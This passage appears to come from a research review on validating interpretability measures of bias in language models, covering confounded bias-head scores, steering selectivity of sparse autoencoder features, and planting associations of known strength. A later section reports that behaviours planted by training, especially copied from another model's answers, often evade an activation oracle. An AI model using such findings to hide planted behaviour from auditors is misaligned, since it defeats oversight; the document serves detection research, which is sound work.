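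*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method that scores attention heads for social bias by comparing a model's fair and unfair answers. It also scored the heads by comparing long and short answers, ignoring fairness. The two sets of scores correlated at −0.95 across the heads of Qwen2.5-7B and at −0.77 across those of Llama-3.1-8B. The bias scores seemed to measure length in reverse, because the unfair answers were mostly short. However, a high correlation with a nuisance variable does not prove that a score measures that variable.

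Alam then asked Qwen the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length, which produced the missing long unfair answers and short fair ones. Among the brief answers, length explained 1% of the variance in the score of the supposed bias heads, which refuted the length explanation Alam had expected to hold. The type of prompt explained 64% of the variance across all the answers.

The experiment did not restore support for the bias explanation. Alam's rule counted an answer as unfair only if it picked one of the two groups, so unfair answers nearly always named a group and fair ones seldom did. Unfairness and naming a group matched in 59 of the 60 brief answers, so no analysis of those answers could show which one the score tracked. Researchers can test whether a score tracks a correlated attribute instead of the target only if they can find or create examples that have one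 without the other. Such examples are easy to write for "nurse" and "female", but much harder to produce when the correlated attribute is part of how the researcher defined the target.

### Whether causal measures pass

An intervention is not necessarily better at isolating one concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences generated from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They repeated chosen sentences in the training data to control how strongly two values, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated. They trained linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on hidden states from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

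They first checked whether the features looked separate without intervening. One measure takes the feature that correlates best with each concept and averages those correlations. Another, called disentanglement, uses the share R of a feature's importance that goes to predicting each concept:

disentanglement of a feature = 1 + sum over concepts of R log R

A feature's disentanglement score, computed with logarithms to the base of the number of concepts, is 1 if the feature predicts a single concept and 0 if it predicts all of them equally. Completeness applies the same formula to a concept's spread across features. The autoencoders scored high on disentanglement because most features responded to one concept, and low on completeness because each concept was spread over about ten features. The average correlation for probes held steady until the correlation between concepts in the training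 data passed 0.5.

Those results suggest that steering with a feature should change its own concept and little else. Mueller and colleagues set the best feature for each concept to five times its largest normal value, then used probes on the last layer to record how the log-odds of every concept changed. Their selectivity score is

selectivity = size of the change in the target concept / total size of the changes in unrelated concepts

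The selectivity score divides the change in the target by the summed changes in about eight unrelated values, such as "past tense" and "passive", so it would be roughly one eighth if steering moved everything equally. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across autoencoders, models and training correlations. Steering therefore favoured its target, but in every case the unrelated concepts together moved more than the target did. The best individual features scored higher, up to 1.29.

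Each feature that Mueller and colleagues steered affected several concepts. Correlated training data do not explain this, although they do explain the sensitivity Klein found in probes. When Mueller and colleagues raised the correlation between two concepts from 0.1 to 0.9, average selectivity went up in four of six comparisons. The features also did not interfere with one another, since the effect of steering with two at once almost exactly equalled the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98).

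A causal measure scores an association by the effect of one concept on another, but steering a model toward a concept can also shift unrelated ones. If a researcher steers toward "nurse" and "she" becomes more probable, some of the change may be this general spillover. To count as evidence of an association, the effect should be clearly larger than the effects on concepts that have no reason to be linked with nursing, such as the tense of the sentence.

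A defender of causal measures could reply that steering at five times the largest normal value is a very strong intervention, which makes the experiment a hard test. The features that best detect a concept may also not be the ones that control it, although Mueller and colleagues also tried choosing features by their estimated effect. They did not test ablation or patching, which stay closer to the network's normal operation, and they measured the changes with probes, which could have nuisances of their own. The additivity is also encouraging, because if the effects of features simply add up, researchers may be able to combine several so that the unwanted effects cancel, as in the example with "king" and "queen".

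### Planting an association on purpose

Nuisance tests can detect contamination in a measure without establishing that the rest of the score reflects the association. One further test is to train an association of known strength into a network and check whether the measures detect it. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) does this with BERT. The researchers choose a probability for each occupation, for example that "nurse" will take a male pronoun 10% of the time, and train BERT further on template sentences whose pronouns follow those probabilities. They then hide the pronouns in sentences from 20 new templates and check that BERT's predictions match the chosen probabilities. If they do, the researchers can compare each bias measure with the probabilities in the training text.

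Planting associations shows whether a measure detects an association that is present (its sensitivity) and how often it reports one that is absent (its false alarm rate). Both are otherwise hard to establish. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) gives an example of a good result on a related problem, whether a language model can report that someone has altered its hidden states. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to do this reported all 100 new alterations and raised no false alarms in 100 sham trials, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 3%. Because this model passed the test, the scoring procedure was unlikely to be at fault if other models failed.

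Researchers can also introduce a nuisance variable deliberately. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) linked questions about a profession to a fixed sentence template with a chosen probability, then tested methods for detecting false answers. A method based on how improbable the text was performed nearly perfectly without the link, but its performance fell sharply as the link grew stronger, and most of the other methods also got worse. Manipulating gender and word frequency independently in the same way would show directly which of the two a cosine score tracks.

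Planted associations may be unusually easy to find. In ordinary training, the evidence about nurses is scattered across an enormous body of text, while planting an association usually means briefly training the model further on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training leaves marks in a model's hidden states even when the model processes unrelated text. A method could therefore succeed by detecting the marks of narrow training, which an association learned in the ordinary way would not leave.

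Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting matters. They planted behaviours instead of associations: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They made 61 models from two base models of about a billion parameters, using seven training methods. They applied six methods after the base model was finished. The seventh worked the behaviour into the data for one of the original training stages, which is closer to how a model would acquire it in practice.

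Researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried to uncover the behaviours with four techniques, including steering, the logit lens and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states.

| How the behaviour got into the model | Share of attempts in which the oracle identified it |
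|---|---|
| All seven training methods, average | 41.1% |
| Worked into an original training stage | 10.8% |
| Copied from another model's answers, average | 16.3% |

In the last row, a fresh model learned the behaviour by training on the answers of a model that already had it. Although the behaviour was about equally strong, the oracle usually missed it in these copies and in the more realistically trained models. The easiest training method to detect also varied with the behaviour, the technique and the base model. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text, a common way to make planting more realistic, lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

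The techniques may not have failed on the harder models. Szablewski and colleagues matched the models by behaviour, using it as the standard for how strong the planted tendency was. If the measures capture different properties, two models can behave alike but store the tendency in different ways, and different internal scores would then be correct. The same problem applies to a planted stereotype, since researchers can't determine from the training text or the pronouns how strong the link inside the network should be.

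The models are also small, and the behaviours appear only in particular contexts, so the exact rates may not hold for associations between common words. But the study is a good reason not to treat any one planted association as the standard.

A measure's failure to detect planted associations is more informative than its success. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes its results on a small artificial network with known features as a calibration point for the easy case, and planted associations can serve the same purpose. Some methods fail even easy tests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark on artificial data in which sparse autoencoders recovered only 7% to 43% of the known features. A measure that cannot detect a strong planted stereotype, however researchers plant it, would make a poor standard. If a measure detects the stereotype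 after narrow training, it has passed only the easiest version of the test, and researchers should next test it on networks that learned the stereotype from scratch or from another model's ordinary answers.
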